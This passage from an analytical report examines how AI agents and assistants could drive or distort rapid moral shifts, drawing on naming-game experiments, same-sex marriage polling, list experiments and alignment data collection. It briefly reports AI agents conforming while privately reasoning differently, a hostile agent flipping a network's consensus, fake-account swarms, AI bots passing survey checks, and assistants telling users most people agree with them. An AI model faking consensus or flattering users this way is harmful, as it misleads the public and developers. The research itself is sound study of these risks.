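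The agents' advantage came from consistency. They were copies of one model, so their first descriptions were alike, and they changed their wording less than people did. When the researchers told eight agents to stick firmly to their own wording, agreement fell by a further 10 per cent. But the agents' influence on the ideas in the final descriptions more than doubled relative to their influence on the words. When the researchers used a smaller model that could not keep its wording steady, agreement returned to 0.73.

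People rated their willingness to adopt a partner's sentence 0.46 points lower on a five-point scale when they thought the partner was AI. They were more willing to adopt a sentence that resembled what the whole group was writing, and the researchers estimate that a sentence about two standard deviations closer to the group's typical wording would offset this reluctance. Labelling AI agents may therefore protect a group while there are few of them, but less so once their wording has become the norm. Players in the group with eighteen agents were also less satisfied with the description they had settled on, but went along with it, as people do when a norm persists after losing support.

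These results need to be replicated before anyone relies on the exact percentages. Chen and colleagues ran only one group per condition, so we don't know how much two all-human groups would differ, and the group with eighteen agents had only six people. The game also had no moral content, and people had no reason to defend one description of a shape over another. Chen's agents were present from the start, so the experiment shows how agents can influence a new norm. It doesn't show whether they can overturn an established one, as the committed minority did in Centola's naming game.

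### Agents that agree with one another

Public places online may contain many AI agents that also respond to one another. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 2024) ran the naming game with only AI agents. Groups of 24 settled on a shared name without being told to. They also tended to favour particular names, even when individual agents showed no preference at the start. The bias appeared by an agent's third interaction, because agents reacted differently to the same history depending on which name had succeeded.

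Committed agents could then flip the convention, but the number needed varied widely. With one model, a single committed agent in a group of 48, or 2 per cent, was enough to displace a name the agents favoured less. With another model, displacing a favoured name took 67 per cent. Agents built on a third model abandoned the less favoured name with no committed agents at all. Centola's 25 per cent is therefore no guide to populations of AI agents. A network of AI accounts could settle on a position that no operator chose, or one hostile agent could push the network to a position, and people reading the posts would see wide agreement.

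*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a paper on pluralistic ignorance among AI agents, cites earlier findings that such agents yield to group pressure and suppress minority opinions over time, and that their private reasoning can differ from what they write. Agreement among AI agents may therefore be poor evidence even of what each agent would answer alone. Ashery's games included no people, so it is still unclear whether such agreement would influence anyone.

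### Mixed networks and discussion threads

In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) measured something close to a perceived norm. They gave each position in a five-by-five grid a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at every position read the neighbouring statements, picked the one the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it to fit the group's views. One grid had only people, one had half people and half copies of Grok, and the others had only copies of Grok.

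The researchers scored statements as −1, 0 or 1 and used the variance to measure polarisation. The final variance was 0.20 in the mixed grid, 0.45 in the all-human grid and 0.36 on average in the all-AI grids. In the mixed grid, the statements against the claim disappeared. The researchers ran the human and mixed grids only once each, so the difference between them may be due to chance rather than AI helping the group to agree. They ran the all-AI version 21 times, and the reported margin of error implies that single runs varied by about 0.3, more than the gap of 0.25 between the mixed and human grids.

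AI can also widen a discussion. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), 221 students took part in nine online discussion threads over four days, some of which included AI agents. The share of students who received no reply fell from 63 per cent in human-only threads to 27 per cent with ordinary agents and 21 per cent with agents playing particular characters. The students' contributions also became more varied, as their average similarity fell from 0.40 to about 0.30. Threads simulated with AI agents alone were much more uniform than real Reddit threads on the same subjects. A few agents that answer neglected posts may therefore draw out more of what people think, making a false consensus harder to sustain. Chen's players, by contrast, earned money for matching one another, which probably made them quicker to copy.

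The Reddit experiment by Oda and colleagues is the only test here on a public platform with users who did not know they were in a study. It covered 2,442 people and tested praise rather than opinions. Awards did not make recipients more active. The researchers also looked for effects on people who read or answered the recipients' later posts. Only awards from human-looking accounts that praised someone's moral integrity seemed to bring those posts more votes, and that effect disappears under a stricter test that corrects for the many comparisons. Recipients were also more likely to reply to an apparent human than to a labelled bot.

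### When people know the crowd is artificial

In Lee and Lee's study, 127 people discussed questions with three agents they knew were AI. Unanimous opposition from the agents moved opinions on facts more than on values. The study also tested a gradual shift, in which one agent disagreed with the participant from the start and the other two switched to its side one after the other. On factual questions, people ended up more confident than those who had faced a single dissenter throughout, even though the evidence had not improved. The gradual shift resembles a dynamic norm message, except that participants watch opinions change instead of reading about it. But when agents sounded repetitive or switched without explanation, some participants suspected coordination and kept their original view.

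*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) similarly reports that people changed their attitudes more when another AI agent in the conversation accepted the argument first, especially if they had chatted with the agents beforehand. Other findings are mixed. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a study in which people did not treat agreement among several AI agents as a sign of reliability. It also describes studies in which AI characters who shared participants' identities encouraged them to donate or changed participants' views on social issues.

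These experiments show that a visible group of AI agents can sway the person watching it, but not that it changes the person's view of what other people believe, which a cascade requires. Someone who knows that three agents are software learns nothing from them about what the neighbours believe.

### Assistants that report what "most people" think

An AI assistant can tell users what their neighbours think, much as the researchers in Riyadh did with husbands. No experiment seems to have tested how such claims about moral questions affect users, or how often assistants make them unprompted.

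Assistants that adapt to their users might give different answers to different people. If one told both supporters and opponents of a custom that most people agreed with them, both groups might speak up more confidently, and both would be surprised by the opposition.

Even if an AI gave the same true answer to everyone who asked, it might not create common knowledge, because each person might not know how many others had heard it. Suppose 80 per cent of a town would like to drop a custom, but each of them will break it openly only if they expect at least half the town to do the same. An assistant gives the correct figure to anyone who asks. If only people who have heard the figure will act, a user expects 80 per cent of those people to join in. The user will therefore act only if they think at least 62.5 per cent of the town (0.5/0.8) has heard it.

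Knowing that assistants are popular doesn't bring q anywhere near that. If half the town uses one and a tenth of those users have asked about the custom, q is 5 per cent. q would be higher if an assistant raised the subject with everybody, or if its developer announced publicly what it would say. In the Mexican radio study, it mattered whether people could assume that the whole village was listening. Nobody seems to have tested whether people see a shared assistant as more like the loudspeaker or the private CD. Personalised answers would make it seem more like the CD, because users could no longer assume that others had heard the same thing.

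### From an AI message to a public cascade

The evidence is strongest at the start of the chain, where an AI system talks to one person:

| Step | Best evidence | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI changes a private view | Controlled conversations, including a few on moral cases | It happens, though most of the change fades |
| The person shows the new view | Petition signatures, words picked up from chatbots | It happens for easy acts and for vocabulary |
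| Others revise the perceived norm | Artificial feeds, the Mexican broadcast, election news in Pittsburgh | It happens, but the signal did not come from people whom AI had persuaded |
| They act on the revised norm | Job sign-ups in Riyadh, donations in Pittsburgh | It happens where people already wanted to act |
| Their acts move still more people, with k above 1 | The naming game, with human confederates | It happens for names, but nobody has shown it for a moral norm |

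No study has followed an AI message through all five steps, and even if each step works when tested alone, the whole sequence may fail. The people whom AI persuades may be the least likely to speak, and those who hear them may already know their views.

Researchers could test the sequence with existing online groups. In some groups, an AI system would privately persuade a few members. In others, the same number of labelled AI agents would argue the case in front of everyone, and a third set would have no AI. The researchers would then ask the members whom AI had not contacted what they believed, what they thought the others believed and whether they had said anything about it. Because members influence one another, each group would count as one observation. With 24 members per group, as in Chen's game, and 20 groups in each of the three arms, this would take 1,440 people, about a tenth of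 the number in the petition experiments.

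## Backlash and reversal after rapid change

Even if AI set off a rapid moral shift, the shift might not last. American support for same-sex marriage is one of the few cases where pollsters have recorded both a long rise and the start of a fall.

### The decline since 2023

Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports a poll from May 2026 in which 65 per cent of adults supported legal same-sex marriage. The figure had been 69 per cent in 2024 and 68 per cent in 2025. Most of the change came from Republicans, as the comparison with earlier polls shows:

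| Share of adults who agree | All | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage should be legal, 2022 to 2026 | 71% → 65% | 55% → 37% | 73% → 67% | 87% → 87% |
| Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable, 2022 to 2026 | 71% → 62% | 56% → 35% | 72% → 64% | little change, now 81% |
| Changing one's gender is morally acceptable, 2021 to 2026 | 46% → 38% | 22% → 5% | 48% → 42% | 67% → 60% |

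*Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone, with a margin of error of plus or minus 4 points. The difference between two such polls has a margin of error of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, so the six-point fall is only slightly larger than the margin. Chance is still unlikely to explain the fall, because support was 71 per cent two years in a row and has fallen in every poll since.

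The fall in Republican support is much clearer. If about 300 of the respondents were Republicans, the margin of error is about 7 points on their figure and about 10 on the difference between two polls, well below their 18-point fall. The trend among independents is harder to read, since their support was 73 per cent in 2022, 76 in 2025 and 67 in 2026.

Support for marriage equality has fallen by about 2 points a year since 2023, roughly as fast as it had risen over the long term. Republican support is back at its 2015 level (Lotz, 2026, *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks*). It rose 18 points in about six years, then fell by the same amount in four.

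Bias measured on the Project Implicit website also rose after the long fall described earlier, but only slightly. Charlesworth and colleagues studied 2.5 million new responses from 2021 to 2024 on seven kinds of bias, weighting them to keep the mix of ages and politics constant. Anti-gay bias on the sorting task had dropped from 0.31 in 2007 to 0.11 by 2021, then rose to 0.12. People's stated preference for straight over gay people, on a scale from −3 to +3, had dropped from 0.61 to 0.08, then rose by about 0.01.

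Expressed as percentages, these increases are 9 and 10 per cent, which makes them sound larger because the starting values are so close to zero. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2026) called the data misleading, which is a fair criticism of the size of the overall rise. The evidence is stronger that the decline stopped, when earlier trends had pointed to a further 44 per cent fall on the sorting task.

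### Hostility provoked by a gain

People use "backlash" for at least three things. Opponents may become more hostile because the other side has won something. People's opinions may line up more closely with their party, which political scientists call sorting. Or people who had gone along in public may begin to say what they thought all along.

If a group's gain provokes hostility, opposition should rise soon afterwards, especially among people who already disliked the group. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* and found no backlash, which they define as a large, negative and lasting shift in opinion in response to an event. *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (2016) describes how they recruited 2,402 people online and gave each of them one of four invented news stories. The stories were about a state court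 legalising same-sex marriage, a state legislature doing so, a gay pride parade and gun control. People who read about gay rights were no less supportive of same-sex marriage, attached no less importance to it and felt no less warmly towards gay people than those who read about gun control. This held for evangelical Christians and for people who favour social hierarchy.

They then tested the effect of a real gain. In June 2013 the Supreme Court struck down most of the federal law against recognising same-sex marriages and let such marriages resume in California. In the days after, they gave the gun control story to a new sample, whose opinions did not differ from those of people surveyed before the rulings.

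A slow reaction could not have shown up in those few days. But a study summarised in the Williams Institute's *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016) compared surveys from before and after marriage laws changed, and it also found no large or lasting negative reaction among the general public. The main contrary evidence is the rise in bias that Ofosu's team found after 2015 in the states that had not legalised same-sex marriage themselves.

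The timing of the recent decline also counts against the idea that it was a reaction to the marriage ruling. According to Gallup, Republican support for same-sex marriage rose in the years after 2015 and began to fall only in 2023. Republicans could have been reacting to something later, such as the growing prominence of transgender people. Charlesworth and colleagues tested whether hostility had spread from transgender to gay people. Anti-gay and anti-transgender bias rose in the same months, but the researchers never found that anti-transgender bias rose first.

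Cox, Grace and Shields (2026), in *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?*, suggest a milder kind of reaction. In a 2021 Pew survey, six in ten Americans expected gay and lesbian people to gain influence under the Biden administration. Between 2020 and 2025, the share saying the country needed to do more for gay people's equal rights fell from half to 39 per cent. They call this change a "recalibration" rather than a collapse. Someone content with the law in 2025 could answer no without having become any less accepting.

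Hostility may also come from leaders rather than the public. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Elite-led Mobilization and Gay Rights*, based partly on a re-examination of Iowa's 2010 vote on whether to keep its judges, which is widely considered the textbook case of backlash. Organised opposition exists today. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux report that lawmakers in at least 11 states introduced bills or resolutions calling for a ban on same-sex marriage, though most did not advance. Jeffrey Jones of Gallup told Lotz that the 2024 presidential campaign could have contributed to the decline in Republican support for same-sex marriage, but that decline had already started the year before.

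### Party sorting

Party sorting can happen in two ways. Supporters of same-sex marriage may leave the Republican Party while opponents join it, which lowers support among Republicans without changing anyone's mind or the national level of support. Or people may adopt their party's view, a change in individual opinion that only a survey following the same people over time can show.

Until 2025 the polls looked like the first kind. National support for same-sex marriage stayed between 68 and 71 per cent from 2021, while the gap between the parties grew to a record 47 points. A rough calculation shows how many people would have had to change party to lower Republican support from 55 to 37 per cent in four years. If 30 in every 100 adults are Republicans, 16.5 of them are supporters at the start. If supporters left and nobody joined, 8.6 would have to leave, which is more than a quarter of the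 party. If an opponent replaced each supporter who left, 5.4 would have to leave, which is still nearly a fifth of the party. These swaps also could not have lowered national support, which has now fallen to 65 per cent.

Some conservatives therefore probably did change their views. On Project Implicit, conservatives' stated preference for straight people rose from 0.82 to 1.11 between 2021 and 2024, while liberals' preference for gay people grew slightly. The conservative preference rose in 37 of the 41 states with enough data, and the size of the rise in a state was unrelated to Donald Trump's 2020 vote share there. That pattern fits people following national party cues better than people copying their neighbours. However, respondents choose the label "conservative" for themselves, so some of the rise may reflect people changing their label.

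### People who had only gone along

Kuran's account of what happens after a cascade suggests another possibility. Some Republicans may never have approved of same-sex marriage, but told interviewers they did while that was the respectable answer and stopped once it no longer was. If so, stated support should fall, while private opinion should stay level when measured in a way that makes it harder for people to hide their views.

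The Project Implicit results suggest that people speaking more freely doesn't fully explain the reversal. Anti-gay bias changed direction on the sorting task and in people's stated views within a month of each other. For most other biases in the study, the sorting task changed direction about a year before stated views did. Among conservatives, though, stated anti-gay bias rose by about 0.23 standard deviations and the sorting score by about 0.12, so some of the stated change could be people speaking more freely.

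However, a sorting task is a poor substitute for an opinion about marriage law. Pollsters could test the idea better by asking half a sample directly and questioning the other half with the technique used on Saudi men, which conceals each person's answer. If many people hid their opposition in 2022 and are now voicing it, the gap between the two halves' answers should have shrunk since then.

### Why some shifts last

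In Kuran's example societies, the rewards that make a shift easier to start also make it harder to undo. When the opposition became better at rewarding its supporters, the push needed to start a shift fell from 50 points to 20, but the push needed to undo one rose from 30 points to 80.

This protection depends on the rewards staying in place. If a party's leaders and media begin to praise people who reject the new norm, the tipping point inside that party moves back up, and a small push may be enough to reverse a norm that looked secure. Something like this may have happened among Republicans, while Democrats, who faced no such change, did not shift.

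Laws add protection that doesn't depend on day-to-day public approval. More than 800,000 same-sex couples were married by 2025, and they and their relatives have a practical stake in the law. In 2025, the Supreme Court declined a request to overturn its 2015 decision. But 27 states still had same-sex marriage bans in their constitutions in January 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *Virginia will be the fifth state to vote on a constitutional amendment* (2026). The 2015 decision made those bans unenforceable but didn't remove them.

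In November 2026, Virginia voted to repeal the constitutional ban on same-sex marriage that its voters had approved in 2006. The early count was 56 per cent to 43, according to Sugg (2026), in *Virginia votes to officially remove same-sex marriage ban from state constitution*. The result is a useful check on the polls, because people vote in secret and have no interviewer to please. It suggests that majority support for same-sex marriage can last through a few years of decline, at least in one state in a good year for Democrats.

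Generational replacement is the slowest source of support for a new norm and usually the most reliable. According to Kranjac and Wagmiller's figures, it added about half a point a year to acceptance of same-sex relations between 2002 and 2018, and it will continue to do so as long as young people are more accepting than the people they replace. Gallup still finds younger adults more supportive. But among visitors to Project Implicit, the youngest, whose bias had fallen fastest before 2020, reversed fastest afterwards, moving from a slight preference for gay people to almost no preference. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that young people notice and adopt new norms first, whether those norms are more or less accepting.

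### Why copied shifts are fragile

A shift based on copying has none of these supports, so opinion can reverse as quickly as it formed. Suppose public news exactly cancels what the crowd in an information cascade had learned. The next person then decides as if they were the first. If each person's private signal is correct 60 per cent of the time, there is a 76 per cent chance that the next two people start a new cascade, which may run in the opposite direction.

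First names are a good place to look for this pattern because fashion drives their popularity, and no law or penalty sustains it. *How adoption speed affects the abandonment of cultural tastes* analysed more than 100 years of French and American names and found that those that caught on quickly also died out faster. Expectant parents were more hesitant about names that had risen sharply, apparently because they dislike fads. In *You Name It*, Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012) got matching speeds of rise and fall without assuming that anyone dislikes fads, using a model in which names spread like an infection, with delay and memory.

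Both results may overstate the link. *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* found that researchers who study only names or practices that rose and fell overestimate the importance of changes in popularity. Such samples leave out rapid changes that lasted.

Race attitudes in 2020 came closer to a moral case. *The Effects of the 2020 BLM Protests on Racial Bias*, which also used Project Implicit data, found that bias dropped as soon as the Black Lives Matter protests began, then rose for the rest of the year about twice as fast as it had been falling before the protests. The researchers had expected the protests to speed up the decline. Apparently, either many people's underlying associations changed only briefly or the website briefly attracted different visitors.

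### If AI speeds up the first shift

Nobody has observed an AI-driven moral shift, let alone its reversal, so any claim about how long one would last is inferred from the models and cases above.

In the threshold and cascade models, time is measured in rounds of people reacting to one another. If AI makes each round a tenth as long, because people see one another's reactions within minutes, support for a new norm would rise or fall ten times as fast but settle at the same levels. Faster reactions alone would therefore not make a shift more likely to reverse, but they would leave less warning if it did.

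The processes that make a norm last don't speed up in the same way. Generational replacement would add only about a quarter of a percentage point of support in six months. It also takes time for couples to marry, for legislatures to pass laws and for people to find out that a friend is affected. A norm that tipped in six months would depend mostly on the approval people showed one another for its first years, and an opponent with a swarm of fake accounts could use the tools that created that approval to undermine it.

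A new norm's stability would also depend on how the shift began. The norm should be fairly stable if it matched what people already thought in private, but it might not last if it relied on faked popular support and people found out.

Personal assistants could speed up a reversal or slow it down, depending on how long the new view had lasted. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, an assistant with a learning rate of 0.05 takes about 14 steps to close half the gap after its user's values jump. If public opinion turned back before then, the assistant would still be closer to the old view and would speed the user's return to it. If the new view had lasted for 50 steps, the assistant would have learned most of it and would make the user slower to abandon it.

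## Reading public values for AI alignment during a rapid shift

Developers who retrain an assistant while public opinion is shifting have to decide which opinions to train it on. They can observe only what people say. People may say something new because they have changed their minds, because they now feel free to voice an old view, or because they feel pressure to agree. Developers have reason to treat these cases differently.

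### How developers collect values

Most developers use paid raters to train their models. A model writes several answers to the same prompt, raters pick the ones they prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like those. Training usually gives each judgement the same weight regardless of when the rater made it. If support for a view climbs steadily from 40 to 60 per cent over the year in which raters work, the model learns from an average of 50 per cent, which matched public opinion only around the middle of the year.

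Some developers also ask the public what rules a model should follow. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers used Polis, an online platform where people submit statements and vote on one another's. They turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles in plain language, and trained a language model to follow it.

OpenAI compares public views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a fuller exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered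 around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes these disagreements suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest as unworkable or wrong in principle.

OpenAI acknowledges that the method doesn't capture how principles shift over time, and that people need more time to deliberate. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Model Spec "an evolving document", so OpenAI can correct a mistake later. But a second survey would show only that the answers had changed, not why.

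### One rise with three explanations

Suppose a pollster asks whether the law should ban octopus farming, and support rises from 40 to 60 per cent in a year. At least three things could have happened:

| What happened | Stated support | Private support |
|---|---|---|
| People changed their minds | 40% → 60% | 40% → 60% |
| People voiced views they had hidden | 40% → 60% | 60% → 60% |
| People began to conform | 40% → 60% | 40% → 40% |

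The poll gives the same two numbers in every row. If the gap is stated support minus private support, then

change in stated support = change in private support + change in the gap.

When people change their minds, the whole 20-point rise in public support comes from private support. In the other two cases, it comes from the gap (public minus private support), which goes from −20 to 0 when people reveal hidden views and from 0 to +20 when they conform.

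A developer therefore needs to measure private support. A single measurement after the rise would reveal conformity, because private support would still be 40 per cent. But private support would be 60 per cent with either changed minds or surfaced views, so only a measurement from before the rise can distinguish them. Because nobody knows which issue will move next, developers would have to measure private opinion regularly on many issues where opinion seems stable.

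The usual tool for measuring hidden opinions is the list experiment, which Bursztyn's team used to conceal Saudi men's answers. Researchers show a random half of the sample four harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, about 60 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement, and researchers can estimate this without anyone revealing their own view.

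This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 1, then with n people in each group the margin of error is

1.96 × √(2/n).

For a sample of 1,000 split in two, the margin of error is about 12 points, compared with 3 for a direct question. A survey of that size could detect the 20-point gap in the conformity case, but detecting a 5-point gap would take more than 6,000 people.

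### What list experiments found on same-sex marriage

Critics of American polls suspected that people were exaggerating their support for same-sex marriage. In *Are Survey Respondents Lying about Their Support for Same-Sex Marriage?*, the political scientists Lax, Phillips and Stollwerk tested this with a nationally representative sample from 2013. Collins reports in *Do Americans Really Support Same-Sex Marriage?* that indirect questioning of the 1,878 participants gave an estimate of about 60 per cent support, slightly more than direct questioning did. The researchers concluded that any misreporting went in both directions.

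A larger experiment asked about more than marriage. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson (2017), in *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment*, surveyed 2,516 online workers in November 2012:

| Answer | Asked directly | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes legal same-sex marriage | 18.8% | 23.0% (not significant) |
| Would not be happy with a gay, lesbian or bisexual manager | 16.2% | 27.0% |
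| Does not think discrimination in hiring should be illegal | 14.4% | 24.7% |

People hid their views on the workplace much more than their views on marriage law. The sample was younger and more liberal than the country, so the levels don't describe Americans in general. Coffman and colleagues also tried the method on eight harmless statements and found a significant difference for only one, which suggests that the longer list doesn't usually inflate the answers. Listo, Muñoz and Sansone, in *Measuring the Sources of Taste Based Discrimination Using List Experiments*, also found hidden opinions in a national sample in Chile, where people underreported their discomfort with gay individuals by 15 to 23 points.

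A survey's overall figure can look accurate because errors in different groups cancel out. For *Two-Sided Sensitivity Bias in Surveys*, Díaz, Díez and Dion surveyed 1,200 Argentines in 2015, five years after same-sex marriage became legal there. Direct questions and a list experiment both put support for it at 53 per cent. But direct questions put support at 63 per cent among men and 49 per cent among women, while the list experiment put it at 44 and 62 per cent. The margins of error were wide, and Díaz and colleagues say their sample was too small to settle whether the groups really differed. If they did, a developer could get the national figure right and still train an assistant on the wrong view of what men or women think.

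Referendum results are another way to check what people tell pollsters. Coffman and colleagues cite a finding that polls were further from the results in referendums on same-sex marriage than in those on other issues. Some opponents of same-sex marriage may have misled pollsters, but their side may also have been better at getting people to vote.

The evidence therefore doesn't suggest that many Americans were only pretending to support same-sex marriage when support was rising. But these experiments date from 2012 and 2013, so they can't show whether people are hiding their views now that support has fallen.

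Private opinion isn't always a better alignment target than public opinion. A man who feels uneasy about a gay manager but says he would be happy with one may be hiding his real values. Or he may be ashamed of the unease and sincerely believe he ought to get over it. A list experiment would count him the same way in both cases, so a developer would still need to ask which answer he would stand by.

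### Wording, order and "not sure"

Two pollsters' results can differ by more than public opinion changes in several years. Gallup's May telephone poll (2026) found 65 per cent in favour of same-sex marriage, 32 per cent against and 3 per cent with no opinion. In late June, YouGov (2026) found 54 per cent in favour of legal same-sex marriage and 33 per cent against among 1,606 members of its online panel. Its July poll again found 54 per cent in favour, with 32 per cent against and 13 per cent "not sure", according to Christianity Daily's *Support for Same-Sex Marriage Falls to 54%, Down From 71% Peak* (2026).

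Opposition is the same in the May and July polls. Among people who took a side, support was 67 per cent in Gallup's poll and 63 per cent in YouGov's, so most of the 11-point difference in overall support disappears. Many people who choose "not sure" on a screen would probably say yes to an interviewer who didn't offer that option. The firms also worded the question and recruited people differently, so the "not sure" option may not be the only cause of the difference.

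The headline in Christianity Daily compares YouGov's 54 per cent with Gallup's peak of 71 per cent, which makes it look as if support fell by 17 points. YouGov's own figure was 55 per cent in December 2025, January 2026 and March 2026, so it had hardly changed. A developer who inferred a trend from news reports could mistake a change of pollster for a moral shift.

The order of questions can have a similar effect. When Gallup asked about same-sex marriage without first asking about gay rights, 33 per cent were in favour in March 2004 and 32 per cent in July. In May, when it asked about gay rights first, 42 per cent were in favour. Support is unlikely to have risen by about ten points and fallen back within four months, so Gallup keeps the two series separate.

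Question wording also affects the answers, but less predictably. *Gay Marriage Tends to be More Popular than Same-Sex Marriage* cites a 2009 online survey in which support was lowest for "homosexual" couples, higher for "same-sex" couples and highest for "gay and lesbian" couples, but describes the overall evidence on wording as mixed. The safest way to track a fast shift is to keep asking the same question in the same place in the questionnaire, and to test new wording on half the sample before switching to it.

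### Answers that people didn't write

Online polls reduce the pressure to please an interviewer, but they are easier for AI to fake. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI system could fill in online surveys while passing nearly all of researchers' checks for bots. A poll that would otherwise show 54 per cent saying yes would show about 60 if one respondent in eight were a bot instructed to say yes. A list experiment would not prevent this, because it protects people who are afraid to answer honestly, and a bot can be told what number to give.

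Telephone and face-to-face interviews are harder to fake on a large scale than online surveys, but people may hide their opinions from an interviewer. Developers could use both methods and look for disagreements between the results. They also have to check whether their own raters are asking a chatbot which answer is better. A developer who trains on such judgements is partly aligning the system with another AI system, while believing it is learning from people.

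### Moral change or noise

People also give inconsistent answers when nothing around them has changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers analysed answers from the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks.

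On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict each person's choices. The error rate was 16 points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. For three of the four training sessions, the models' predictions also got worse the further a choice came after training.

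Some people relied on fewer and fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case a model should learn from their earlier choices, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case it should learn from the later ones. Their choices would look the same in both cases, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need people's reasons as well. OpenAI's participants did explain their rankings, so repeating that exercise could show whether their reasons had changed too.

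Inconsistency also makes panels harder to interpret. Suppose someone gives an answer other than their usual one 10 per cent of the time. Across two interviews, their answers will differ 18 per cent of the time even if their view stays the same. A third interview makes real change much easier to identify. A steady opponent has a 0.9 per cent chance of answering no, yes and yes, compared with 73 per cent for someone who really changed their mind after the first interview. The 10 per cent is only a guess for questions about social norms, since the kidney experiment covered days and unfamiliar choices.

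A panel can also show who is conforming. If researchers ask members in each survey what share of the public they think agrees, they can see whether people changed their own answers after their estimates rose. They can then run a list experiment among only those who switched. In a panel of 5,000 where a fifth had switched, the sample would be 1,000, enough to tell whether most of them privately held the new view.

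### Which changes a system should follow

When a shift reveals views people already held, the old target was wrong, and the developer has little reason to wait before correcting it. When people are only conforming, their private opinions haven't changed, so the old target still describes what they believe. The decision is harder when people have really changed their minds, because they may have done so for good or bad reasons. Four tests could help a developer decide whether to update the target, though each can go wrong.

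**Endorsement on reflection.** Researchers could tell people how their views changed, give them time to think and ask whether they still hold the new view. This could catch some of the people whom a fake crowd had swayed. But people are good at finding reasons for views they already have, and may not know what changed their minds. People who write with an AI assistant can mistake its suggestions for their own ideas. Thinking longer doesn't guarantee a settled answer either. In the kidney experiment, people who took longer over their choices were slightly less consistent, perhaps because they found the choices harder.

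**Exposure to counterarguments.** People are more likely to have thought a view through if they still hold it after hearing a good case against it. Support for same-sex marriage does well on this test, because Americans heard the opposing case through years of referendums. The result depends on who presents the other side, however. AI can be so persuasive that a chatbot arguing against the new view could make many sincere changes look shallow, so the old and new views should face equally skilled opponents. The test also seems inappropriate for some changes. Few people would want villagers who had come to reject wife-beating to hear the best case for it before their new view counted.

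**Independence of judgements.** If many people took their view from the same source, their agreement is weak evidence that the view is right. When any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, n people are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 people and a correlation of just 0.05, that is about 20. But nobody forms moral views alone, and a man who changes his mind after his brother comes out has learned something from another person. It makes more sense to ask whether people adopted a conclusion because others held it or because others gave them a reason. How much independence matters also depends on why public opinion counts. It matters a great deal if developers treat opinion as evidence of what is right. It matters less if they think people are entitled to be served according to their own values, wherever those came from.

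**No influence from the system itself.** A developer shouldn't treat a view as support for its assistant's values if the assistant produced that view. Applied strictly, this would rule out almost every future change, including good ones, because so many people now use AI. If an assistant correctly told people that most of their neighbours shared their doubts, and they stopped hiding them, the developer would have no good reason to ignore the result. A more workable rule is to measure the assistant's influence and require any change it contributed to heavily to pass the other tests without its help.

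### A target the system moves

An AI system can change the values that people later use to judge it, a problem that Großmann (2026) calls "performative target shift" in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He takes this as one reason to think that alignment has no well-defined target.

Regular updates don't solve the problem. Suppose an assistant leans 5 points to one side of public opinion on a 100-point scale, and each year its users move a tenth of the way towards it. If the developer keeps the original target, opinion can never move more than 5 points. If the developer re-surveys the public and retrains the assistant every year, but the same lean returns each time, opinion moves half a point a year for as long as this continues. After 20 years it has moved 10 points. The gap measured each year is still 5 points, so nothing seems to be getting worse.

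Keeping the original target for ever would leave people with the kind of lag that Tomašev and colleagues describe. It would be better to measure the assistant's influence on opinion directly. When a developer changes how its assistant handles a moral question, it could release the new version to randomly chosen groups at different times and compare their opinions before everyone has it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in support, it would need about 39,000 people in each group. A company with millions of users could manage that, but few outside researchers could, and users would have to agree to take part. The comparison would also understate the influence if people in different groups talked to one another.

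Großmann considers another reply, Gabriel and Keeling's proposal to align AI with principles that come from a fair process instead of with a fixed set of values. He finds this more plausible than assuming that one set of values is correct, but points out that someone still has to decide which process is fair. That is a real difficulty, but a smaller one, because people who disagree about euthanasia can still agree that fake accounts and the company's own chatbot shouldn't decide the result.

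### Does waiting favour the old norm?

While the tests run, the assistant keeps following the old norm, which never had to pass them. Many people held that norm because their parents did, or because they were afraid to say otherwise. The delay prolongs the harm the norm does, as it would have for gay couples if a developer in 2005 had insisted on several years of evidence before its assistant treated their relationships as equal to others.

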